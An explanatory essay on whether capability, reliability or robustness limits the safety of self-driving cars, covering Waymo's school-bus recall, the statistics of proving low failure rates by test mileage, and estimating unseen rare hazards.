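# Reliability, Robustness and Capability as Limits on the Safety of Self-Driving Cars and Other Autonomous Systems

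## What capability, reliability and robustness mean for a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software replace the human driver. The best-known are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading company. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026. Engineers class these cars as Level 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 vehicle does all of the driving and handles its own failures, but only within set areas or conditions.

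Researchers disagree about what now limits the safety of self-driving cars. The cars may lack abilities that a good driver has, they may have those abilities but not apply them every time, or they may lose them when the weather or the street changes. Developers need to know which, because the remedies differ: a larger model, a search for faults in the existing one, or tighter limits on where the cars go. The same question arises for AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

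Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, and developers usually measure it as average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it can do, over many repetitions in the conditions its designers built it for. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those the designers assumed or the training data contained. Safety means keeping the risk of harm acceptably low. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for malfunctions, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk" and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

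An autonomous machine can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable, as Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*. Koopman and Widen's list of incidents includes a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It did so as intended, and its makers had to recall it. A robotaxi that stops whenever its software reports low confidence is unreliable as a taxi but seldom hits anything.

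### How a driving system works

Driving software has four jobs: sensing, prediction, planning and control. For sensing, a Waymo car uses cameras to read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar (which times the reflections of laser pulses) to measure the shape and distance of objects, and radar to track speed. Radar also works through rain, fog and dust. A detailed stored map adds what the company already knows about the street. Prediction estimates what each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will do next. Planning then chooses a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it, and control turns the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration.

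Early developers built a separate module for each of these jobs, such as one model to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Engineers could inspect each module alone, but a programmer had to decide in advance what one module should pass to the next, and anything left out was lost. An end-to-end system instead uses a single neural network that takes in raw sensor data and puts out driving commands. During training, an error in the final driving decision adjusts the whole network, so it learns which information to keep. Tesla and the British company Wayve have adopted this approach. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

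Waymo's current design lies between a modular system and a single end-to-end network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses the sensor data into objects and a slower vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, for unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the slow component can indicate that the car should turn around anyway. A third component combines the two, predicts what others will do and proposes a trajectory, which separate software checks before the car follows it. Waymo trains the three components together, so the system is end-to-end in one sense and modular in another. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues convincingly that both camps exaggerate the difference. For example, Wayve's own diagram of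 its supposedly single network includes a "safety expert sub-system". The designs still differ in how easily engineers can diagnose a fault. When a modular car wrongly passes a school bus, engineers can check whether the bus was missing from the list of objects or the fault arose later, whereas a single network has fewer intermediate results to inspect.

Every such system has an operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its designers intend it to work in. With older machines, a person kept the machine within its domain, as a pilot does by declining to take off in a storm. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car has to do this itself, which includes responding sensibly when an unexpected downpour puts it outside its domain mid-journey.

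Driverless cars also use remote assistance, which is help that a person gives over a network when the vehicle's software is unsure what to do. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants answer specific requests from the car, do not steer it, and give advice that the software may reject. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American operators how often their assistants step in, and all seven refused to disclose it. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell how much the cars' performance depends on human help.

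### Stopping for a school bus

When children get on or off an American school bus, the bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. The Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* requires drivers coming from either direction to stop before reaching the bus. They may move again only when the bus sets off, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the warning signal ends. Drivers on the far side of a divided road need not stop, but a left-turn lane does not count as a division. Other states have different rules for four-lane roads and roads with medians (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

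The manoeuvre requires the car to recognise the bus, read its signals, work out whether the rule applies on this road, stop, and stay stopped until one of the conditions for moving again is met.

Waymo's cars can stop for a school bus. Staying stopped has been the trouble. In September 2025 one of them came to a halt at a bus in Atlanta, then drove around its front and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. This incident led the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open the investigation that NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes. Waymo later gave its explanation of the wider problem in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had built in a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A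 software release in August 2025 then changed the method for predicting what other road users intended. After that change, the software sometimes computed that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and sent the car forward. The sensors were working throughout. This is a failure of reliability, since the cars had the ability and applied it inconsistently. (A fix followed in November 2025, though most of the incidents came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).)

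A car that stops every time in daylight but misses the flashing lights in fog, by contrast, has a robustness failure. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, reports a real case in which an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had collected no training data in rain or in construction zones. The system could detect people in the conditions it had learned from, but yellow raincoats fell outside those conditions.

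A car that cannot recognise a bus driver waving it on lacks a capability. It would fail at this part of the manoeuvre every time, but it would simply wait until the stop arm folded, losing a few seconds and putting nobody in danger. The Atlanta car was more capable but less safe. In its recall notice, Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, which is somewhat reassuring, but a car that drives past a stop arm while children are about is relying on none of them stepping out.

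### Why averages mislead

Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a day and handles 99.9% of them correctly. That score would top most tables of AI test results, but the fleet's cars would still drive past a bus's stop arm ten times a day on average (10,000 × 0.001).

The fleet in the example is larger than any that exists, but not absurdly large. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a January 2026 statement quoted by Blad that its cars dealt with "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". At a 99.9% success rate, the cars would fail in one of every thousand encounters. If Waymo multiplies its fleet by five and the software stays the same, failures also multiply by five. Developers would then have to cut the failure rate to a fifth to keep the daily number of failures where it was.

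Raw counts of violations are also misleading unless they are divided by the number of encounters with school buses. Human drivers in the United States break the school bus laws an estimated 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based figure from the state directors of pupil transport, while Waymo's cars have committed a few dozen violations. Peña was confident that Waymo's cars do better than people around school buses. That may be right, but the two counts alone don't show it.

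An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a four-part measure of reliability, makes this point about AI agents. Two agents can have the same success rate while one fails on the same few tasks every time and the other fails at random. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails on. Similarly, if all ten daily failures happen on wide roads with a left-turn lane, the operator can route its cars elsewhere on school mornings, but it can't do this if the failures could happen on any road.

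### Three answers to what limits safety

Koopman is the clearest advocate of the view that reliability and robustness are the limit. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that safety depends on edge cases, meaning any situations missing from or under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find them unusual. Many combine ordinary things in a way that matters. For example, a car should stop and then go at a fixed stop sign even if a pedestrian has a hand on the pole, but if a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign. Each edge case is rare, but together they make up a large share of the risk, and there are too many to collect. Koopman thinks that handling enough of them is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all, and that remote assistants are therefore a safety-critical part of the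 vehicle.

Waymo agrees that better AI is insufficient, although it is much more optimistic about its own cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no refresh button. Waymo responds by supplementing the model with several kinds of sensor, maps, and the separate check on each trajectory. As Axios observes, Waymo has an interest here, since a standard of proof based on years of driverless miles favours the company that has them.

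The opposing view is that rare failures come from a lack of capability. Tesla and Wayve appeal to what AI researchers call the Bitter Lesson, the observation that simple designs, given more data and computing power, tend to beat designs full of human engineering. If that holds for driving, a car that mishandles the worker's stop sign has not yet learned enough about road works, and more data and larger models will fix the problem. Some of the evidence for this view comes from Waymo, which has moved from many small models to a few large ones and reports gains from scale like those seen in language models. Waymo also relies on a vision-language model to interpret a police officer's hand signals, but it finds such models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. The two camps mainly disagree about whether larger models will reduce failures in rare situations fast enough to outpace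 the growth of the fleets.

Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, defend a third answer, that safety is a property of the whole system of software, people, roads and rules. Their best evidence is the San Francisco Fire Department's 74 reports of robotaxis interfering with its work. Often the car blocked a fire crew because it had stopped when its software could not handle the scene safely. Stopping was not reckless, and making the same car more reliable would only make it stop this way more consistently. Koopman and Widen also don't think that fewer total deaths would be enough to show that the cars are safe. They imagine automation that halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths, and they expect many people to reject it. They would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which is low overall risk.

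This is a persuasive account of what safety means, but as an account of what to fix, it is closer to the other views than it first appears. Koopman and Widen concede that a car company cannot analyse every hazard of a city's traffic. They propose rules of behaviour instead, such as pulling out of the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is near. The software must then follow that rule every time, including at night and in heavy traffic. Koopman appears on two sides of this argument because one can believe both that software fails too often and that perfect software would still leave some of the harm.

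### Is the distinction only verbal?

A sceptic could reply that these terms describe one thing, because any failure is a missing ability if the ability is described narrowly enough. The Atlanta car could be said to have lacked the ability to remain stopped for that bus, from that side street, on that day. Some of the field's own vocabulary encourages this view. ISO 21448, the standard that covers hazards arising without any malfunction, attributes some of them to a "limitation of the technical capability" of the system. Koopman goes further and defines any mistake not caused by an equipment defect as the result of the car meeting something its developers under-trained it on. That makes the capability view true by definition, since more training is always the cure.

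This redescription is always possible, but it discards the information an engineer needs. A workable test that keeps this information is to check how the system performs on a given kind of situation. If it usually succeeds but sometimes fails, the limit is reliability. If it fails when conditions vary, the limit is robustness. If it never succeeds, the limit is capability. The ten daily failures in the imaginary fleet could reflect any of these limits, and the average would be 99.9% in each case.

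| Where the ten failures fall | Success rate there | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered across all 10,000 encounters | 99.9% | Reliability |
| Among 100 encounters in heavy rain | 90% | Robustness |
| In the only ten encounters where an adult with a hand-held stop sign leads the children across | 0% | Capability |

The test is weak because it depends on how a "kind of situation" is defined. Someone who defines kinds narrowly enough after the event can put every failure in a kind of its own, with a success rate of zero. The fault in the Waymo recall looks like poor reliability when counted among all encounters with stopped school buses, but it might look like a total inability when counted only among encounters in which the software computed that it was blocking the bus. Fixing the kinds before counting avoids this problem, using categories that exist independently of the failures, such as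 those in traffic law or the operational design domain. A fault's history also helps to classify it. By Waymo's account, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the cars had no new skill to learn.

The line between reliability and robustness is less clear. No two encounters with a school bus are identical, so a failure that looks random may depend on a condition such as the angle of the sun. The failure counts as unreliability until someone finds that condition. It then becomes a robustness problem, and is much easier to work on because its cause is known.

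Some failures cannot be traced to a single fault in the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The software had correctly stopped the car and flagged its uncertainty about the signals, but it relied on a person to resolve that uncertainty, and nothing in the design kept the car stopped when that person was wrong.

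## How many miles it takes to demonstrate a low failure rate

A company that calls its cars safe is making a claim about rates, such as deaths per mile or missed stop arms per school bus. The obvious way to support the claim is to drive the cars and count the failures, which takes more miles the rarer the failures are. On American roads in 2013, about one person died for every 92 million miles of driving, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before even zero deaths is much evidence that its cars are safe.

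### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of r failures per mile, and a failure in one mile doesn't change the chance of a failure in the next. The number of failures in n miles then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The probability of exactly k failures is e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!. The probability of no failures is therefore e^(−rn).

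A tester whose cars have driven n miles without a failure can rule out high failure rates. If the true rate were r failures per mile, the chance of driving that far without a failure would be e^(−rn), and smaller still at any higher rate. Testers commonly reject a rate once this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r miles.

To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so they could complete that test for stop arms within a week or two.

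A low death rate is much harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock did the calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. They took the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the human benchmark, so r is 1.09 × 10^−8 and 2.996/r comes to 275 million miles. (They treated each mile as a separate trial and used the binomial distribution, which gives the same number.) A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

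Even a record of no deaths over 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's total to August 2026, would rule out only death rates above 1.5 per 100 million miles, over a third higher than the human rate.

Having 95% confidence in such a result means that a car with a death rate above the benchmark would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that a car that passes is safe can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

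### Measuring a rate, and beating human drivers

The zero-failure bound requires the fewest miles of any test, but it assumes a perfect record. Any large fleet will eventually have deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive to measure their death rate with reasonable precision. The margin of error for a count of x random events is about 1.96/√x, as a share of the count. Reducing it to 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

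Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, it has only an even chance of demonstrating the difference after 5 billion miles, because bad luck can hide a real improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 11 billion miles. For an improvement of 5%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

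The distances shrink quickly for more common events:

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of proving a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

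Over those 11 billion miles, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would be involved in about 99 deaths, compared with about 124 for human drivers. No regulator could treat that much driving as a test to complete before release, because the fleet would have to be deployed on a mass scale before its safety was proven.

Even these distances are optimistic, since they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that many crashes and injuries go unreported. But their fleet of 100 cars now looks small. At the same non-stop pace, a fleet of 3,000 cars like Waymo's would cover 275 million miles in five months, though it would still need 17 years to cover the 11 billion. Schneier was still citing the argument in December 2025, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, after setting out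 two opposed views of whether robotaxis should expand.

### Earlier results for critical software

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of the same problem decades earlier. The usual requirement for a critical system on a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

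By the 3/r rule, a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take, on average, over a million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

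Road death rates are easier to test. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, some 270 times more lenient than the airliner requirement. Butler and Finelli would class it as "moderate reliability", so a few thousand cars can gather useful evidence in years, while an aircraft computer would need centuries. A company loses most of that advantage if it aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

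Developers may not be able to avoid the wait by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as they remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose failure probability was 98% per input after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programmers first find the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

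Redundancy doesn't remove the problem either. If three teams each write a version of a program that fails once in a million runs, and the computer follows the majority, the system should fail about three times in a trillion runs, provided the versions fail independently. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Similarly, in a car where one piece of software checks another, both may fail on the same strange scene, and a tester can only find out how often they do by waiting for it to happen.

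Littlewood and Strigini also express the difficulty as a simple formula. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a probability of T/(T + t) of running for another t hours without failing. When t equals T, this is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for a thousand more, and it would need to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of a billion more.

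British nuclear regulators responded by telling assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. The guidance for airliner software gave no numerical target and specified good engineering practice instead. The nuclear approach seems the sounder one, because it does not depend on a number that nobody can check. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, held that their basic message was still valid, but complained that readers thought they had set a fixed numerical limit. They had argued only that each kind of evidence has a limit to what it can demonstrate, which depends on the system and the budget. Cheap simulation had moved that limit, although it then becomes uncertain whether the simulator is right.

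### Starting from prior knowledge

A developer usually knows something about a car before it goes on the road, but the RAND calculation ignores all of this knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) offers a method, called conservative Bayesian inference, for counting it without exaggerating it.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. No assessor has the evidence to justify that much detail, and when the tests produce few failures or none, the details the assessor made up can determine the result. The conservative method requires only three inputs. The first is an engineering goal, which in the worked example is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 × 10^−10 per mile. The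 second is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal (90% in the example). The third is a floor below which no car's death rate can go, since tyres and engines sometimes fail.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim under test, here that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. For a record with no deaths, Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst-case prior puts all its probability on two death rates. The 90% is at the goal rate, the highest death rate that still meets the goal. The other 10% is at the human rate (strictly, just above it), because among cars that fail the standard, one that only just fails is the most likely to record no deaths.

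The number of miles needed follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to apply using odds. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good (0.9/0.1) and wants to reach 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05), so the odds must be multiplied by 19/9, or 2.11. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by e^((p − ε)n), where p is the death rate per mile for human drivers and ε is the goal for the car. The required n is therefore ln(2.11)/(p − ε), or 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

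The whole saving comes from the 90% prior confidence. With a prior confidence of 10%, the same formula gives 476 million miles, more than RAND's 275 million. With 95%, it gives zero, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was supposed to provide. If an assessor claims 90% when the evidence justifies only 10%, after 69 million failure-free miles they will report 95% confidence that the car matches human drivers, when the correct figure is 19%.

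The method partly guards against wishful thinking. It never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive, and deaths count heavily against a car that was supposed to be nearly perfect. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, showing that a fleet with 43 deaths has a death rate 20% below that of human drivers requires about 5 billion miles under the classical calculation and 79 billion under the conservative method, even with the 90% prior.

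Zhao and colleagues suggest that a confidence of 90% could come from a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. This is reasonable for hazards that stopping removes, but less so where stopping creates a hazard, as when a car stops in front of a fire engine. A company's track record is weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need eight earlier driving systems that all met the goal. Showing by mileage alone that even one of them met it would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

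### Are the miles comparable?

The blog Driverless Future criticizes the RAND argument for treating all miles as alike. About a quarter of American driving in 2015 was on interstate highways, but only about 12% of fatal crashes happened there, which makes a mile on any other road roughly 2.4 times as dangerous. A developer could therefore collect miles quickly by driving on interstates. The blog suggests counting hours of driving or intersections crossed instead. It also argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, but that correction only raises the zero-failure requirement from 275 million miles to 291 million.

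The criticism of mixed mileage is correct, but accepting it increases the number of miles required. A bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of roads and weather in which the cars collected their miles. If a developer wants to show that its cars match human drivers on interstates and, separately, on other roads, each claim needs its own set of failure-free miles, or about 800 million miles in total using the blog's proportions. A robotaxi company that stays off the interstate doesn't need the interstate miles, provided it compares its cars with human drivers on the same streets.

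Failures on different miles are also probably not independent. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one fault can cause a cluster of failures on the same day. Zhao and colleagues admit that their model leaves this out and that this may make their results less conservative.

### Can minor crashes stand in for deaths?

According to Driverless Future, the largest flaw in the RAND argument is that it looks at deaths in isolation. Cars that are good at avoiding minor crashes are probably good at avoiding fatal ones, and a fleet can demonstrate a low injury rate within a few million miles. The blog concedes that the relationship between minor and fatal crashes may differ for software and people, but says it is very hard to think of a plausible reason why a car with far fewer minor crashes would have more fatal ones.

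In one of Koopman's cases, a perception system has trouble detecting people in yellow clothing. It will have no more minor crashes than any other system, but it may hit a road worker at full speed. Minor crashes come mostly from common situations, which developers have trained on heavily, while deaths may come disproportionately from rare ones. Injury rates are still the best early evidence, and a fleet with a higher injury rate than human drivers would clearly have a safety problem. A low injury rate should raise anyone's estimate of safety, but it doesn't put a firm upper limit on deaths.

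The link weakens further with milder events. Developers have long reported disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software during testing. These are plentiful, but Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate is not a measure of safety. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and inattentive ones miss real dangers. As the software improves, safety drivers may also trust it more and watch it less. A company can also lower its rate by discouraging its drivers from intervening.

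### What a software update does to the evidence

All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but driverless cars frequently receive new software. Driverless Future treats this as an advantage, because a company that finds a defect in one car can remove it from every car at once, or ground the whole fleet. The failure rate should therefore fall with each failure, so a model with a constant rate would be too pessimistic.

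Failure rates may well fall on average, but the latest release, which is the one passengers ride with, can still be worse than the one before. Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after an update in August 2025. Littlewood and Strigini warned that in safety-critical software "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded". The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without a failure. By that standard, the mileage count restarts at zero with each release.

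Zhao and colleagues extend their method to calculate how many miles a new version must drive, given the old version's record. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor's strong belief that the old version met the engineering goal applies only partly to the new one. The same numbers apply when a company takes unchanged software to a new city and is 99% or 80% sure that the roads there are no more dangerous.

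A fleet of 3,000 cars at RAND's non-stop pace would cover 19 million miles in about 11 days and 170 million in about three months. An operator that is nearly certain about each update could keep its evidence current, but one that is only fairly sure and releases software every few weeks would never catch up. It could freeze the software to keep its evidence valid, but then every known fault would go unfixed. This choice is especially awkward after a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign that follows could make the earlier mileage obsolete.

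This is the most serious objection to counting miles, and it weakens the companies' case more than RAND's. A total of 200 million miles combines the miles driven by successive versions of the driving system, and the newest version may have driven very little.

### Safe and demonstrably safe

The theory limits what a company can demonstrate about its driverless cars, whose actual death rate may be far lower than the company can prove. Some complex products have been very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that if engineers built something equally reliable today, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

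A fleet with a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers has a 95% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death. The chance is 58% for a fleet that matches human drivers and 34% for one with twice as many deaths per mile. Finishing without a death is some evidence that a fleet is the safest of these three, but the most dangerous one would also do so about a third of the time.

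## Rare events and what simulation can recover

Road testing measures failure rates and also helps developers lower them. When a test car fails, its engineers learn about a hazard and can change the car to handle it, so the next version should be safer. Koopman calls this process "drive/fail/fix". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that it might never make driverless cars acceptably safe, because road hazards may have a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of individually rare hazards make up a substantial share of the total risk. If so, fixing each hazard only after a car has met it would leave much of the risk in place.

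### Two worlds with the same hazard rate

Imagine two worlds in which a driverless car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 100,000 miles on average. The first world has 100 types of hazard, and each type turns up once in 10 million miles. The second has 10,000 types, and each turns up once in a billion miles.

Suppose engineers permanently fix each type of hazard the first time a car meets it. The chance that a type stays unseen for n miles is e^(−rn), where r is its rate per mile. A fleet must drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Over that distance, cars in the first world would meet each type an average of 27 times if it were left unfixed. The chance of missing any given type is therefore e^(−27), or about two in a trillion, so almost no risk remains. In the second world, the average is 0.27 times, and the chance of missing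 a given type is e^(−0.27), or 76%. Engineers there would have fixed about 2,400 types, but the cars would still meet a hazard they couldn't handle every 131,000 miles on average.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented to a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) gave a more extreme example in which a hazard occurs every million miles. If there were 100 types of hazard, engineers would see each one about ten times in a billion miles of testing. If there were 100,000 types, they would see only about 1% of the types, and fixing those would raise the distance between hazards from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

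Real roads probably have both common and rare hazards. Suppose half of the hazard rate comes from 50 types that each occur once every 10 million miles, and half from 5,000 types that each occur once every billion miles. The first 27 million miles of testing would remove 48% of the hazard rate, but the next 243 million would remove only another 14 percentage points. A company that judged its prospects by its early progress would greatly overestimate how much further testing would help.

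The argument assumes that each fix removes only one type of hazard. If the 10,000 types in the second world fall into 100 families of 100, and training a car on one member of a family also teaches it to handle the rest, the second world is equivalent to the first, because each family turns up once in 10 million miles. A car that has learned to detect people in yellow raincoats can probably detect people in yellow overalls too. A car may also handle many strange things the first time it meets them. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), which accepts that driving conditions may be heavy-tailed, notes that not every rare case is difficult, even among those developers never saw. An elephant in the road is very unusual, but the car may only need to notice that something large is in the way and stop.

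When Koopman restated the argument in 2026, he doubted that fixes generalise far, because the right response can depend on a small detail, as with the road worker's stop sign. He also thinks that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant for, and that new cases keep appearing.

The weight of the tail therefore depends partly on the car, because a system that generalises well from each fix faces fewer separate hazards on the same streets. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide about the real world, and his 2026 version has no measurement that would settle whether the tail is heavy.

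### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can't list the hazards that no car has met, but they can estimate how much of the hazard rate those hazards account for. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953 and bears the names of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, requires only a record of past events sorted into types. The probability that the next event will be of a type not yet in the record is approximately

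f₁ / n

where n is the number of events so far and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. To see why, take any one event out of the record. If its type occurs nowhere else, the event would have been a surprise to someone who knew only the others. The share of events that pass this test is f₁/n.

In 270 million miles, a fleet in either world meets about 2,700 hazards, counting repeat encounters with types that engineers have already fixed. In the first world, each type occurs about 27 times, so no type occurs just once and the estimate is zero. In the second world, about 2,061 types occur exactly once, so the estimate is 2,061/2,700, or 76%. In both cases, the engineers get the right answer without knowing how many types exist.

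They can estimate that number too. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives a formula from ecology that estimates the number of unseen types as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the second world f₂ is about 278, so the formula gives roughly 7,600 unseen types, which is correct. The formula is exact only when all types are equally rare, and otherwise tends to underestimate. Böhme compares a software tester to a biologist surveying a forest. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods, belonging to 6,144 species, from about half a hectare of rainforest. They could not collect every animal, so they had to infer what they had missed from what they had collected.

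According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's mean squared error with n events is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the true distribution. With 2,700 events, the typical error is therefore at most about 1.5 percentage points.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to deployed machine-learning systems, treats this as a key step. If engineers label every encounter with a person on foot "pedestrian", they will soon have no types that occur only once, and the estimate will fall to zero. If they also record each person's clothing, posture and distance from the kerb, nearly every encounter will be the only one of its type, and the estimate will approach 100%. It is sensible to group hazards that a single fix would cure, but engineers can learn which hazards those are only by testing the fix.

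Böhme adds that such estimates cover only the failures that testers can recognise. If a car misreads a scene but gets through it by luck, the error may not appear in the record. The calculation also assumes that future events will come from the same distribution as past ones, which is doubtful when a fleet moves to a new city.

Good–Turing also counts all hazards equally, however deadly they are. An error of 1.5 percentage points is small as a share of all hazards, but at one hazard per 100,000 miles it is 1.5 hazards per 10 million miles, about 14 times the human death rate. A fleet with a reassuring estimate could therefore still face a small group of unseen hazards that kill more people than human drivers do.

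### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that because dangerous moments are rare and driving involves a vast number of variables, almost all of the data a car collects contain very little information about danger. They call this problem the curse of rarity, and they consider the shape of the tail "not essential".

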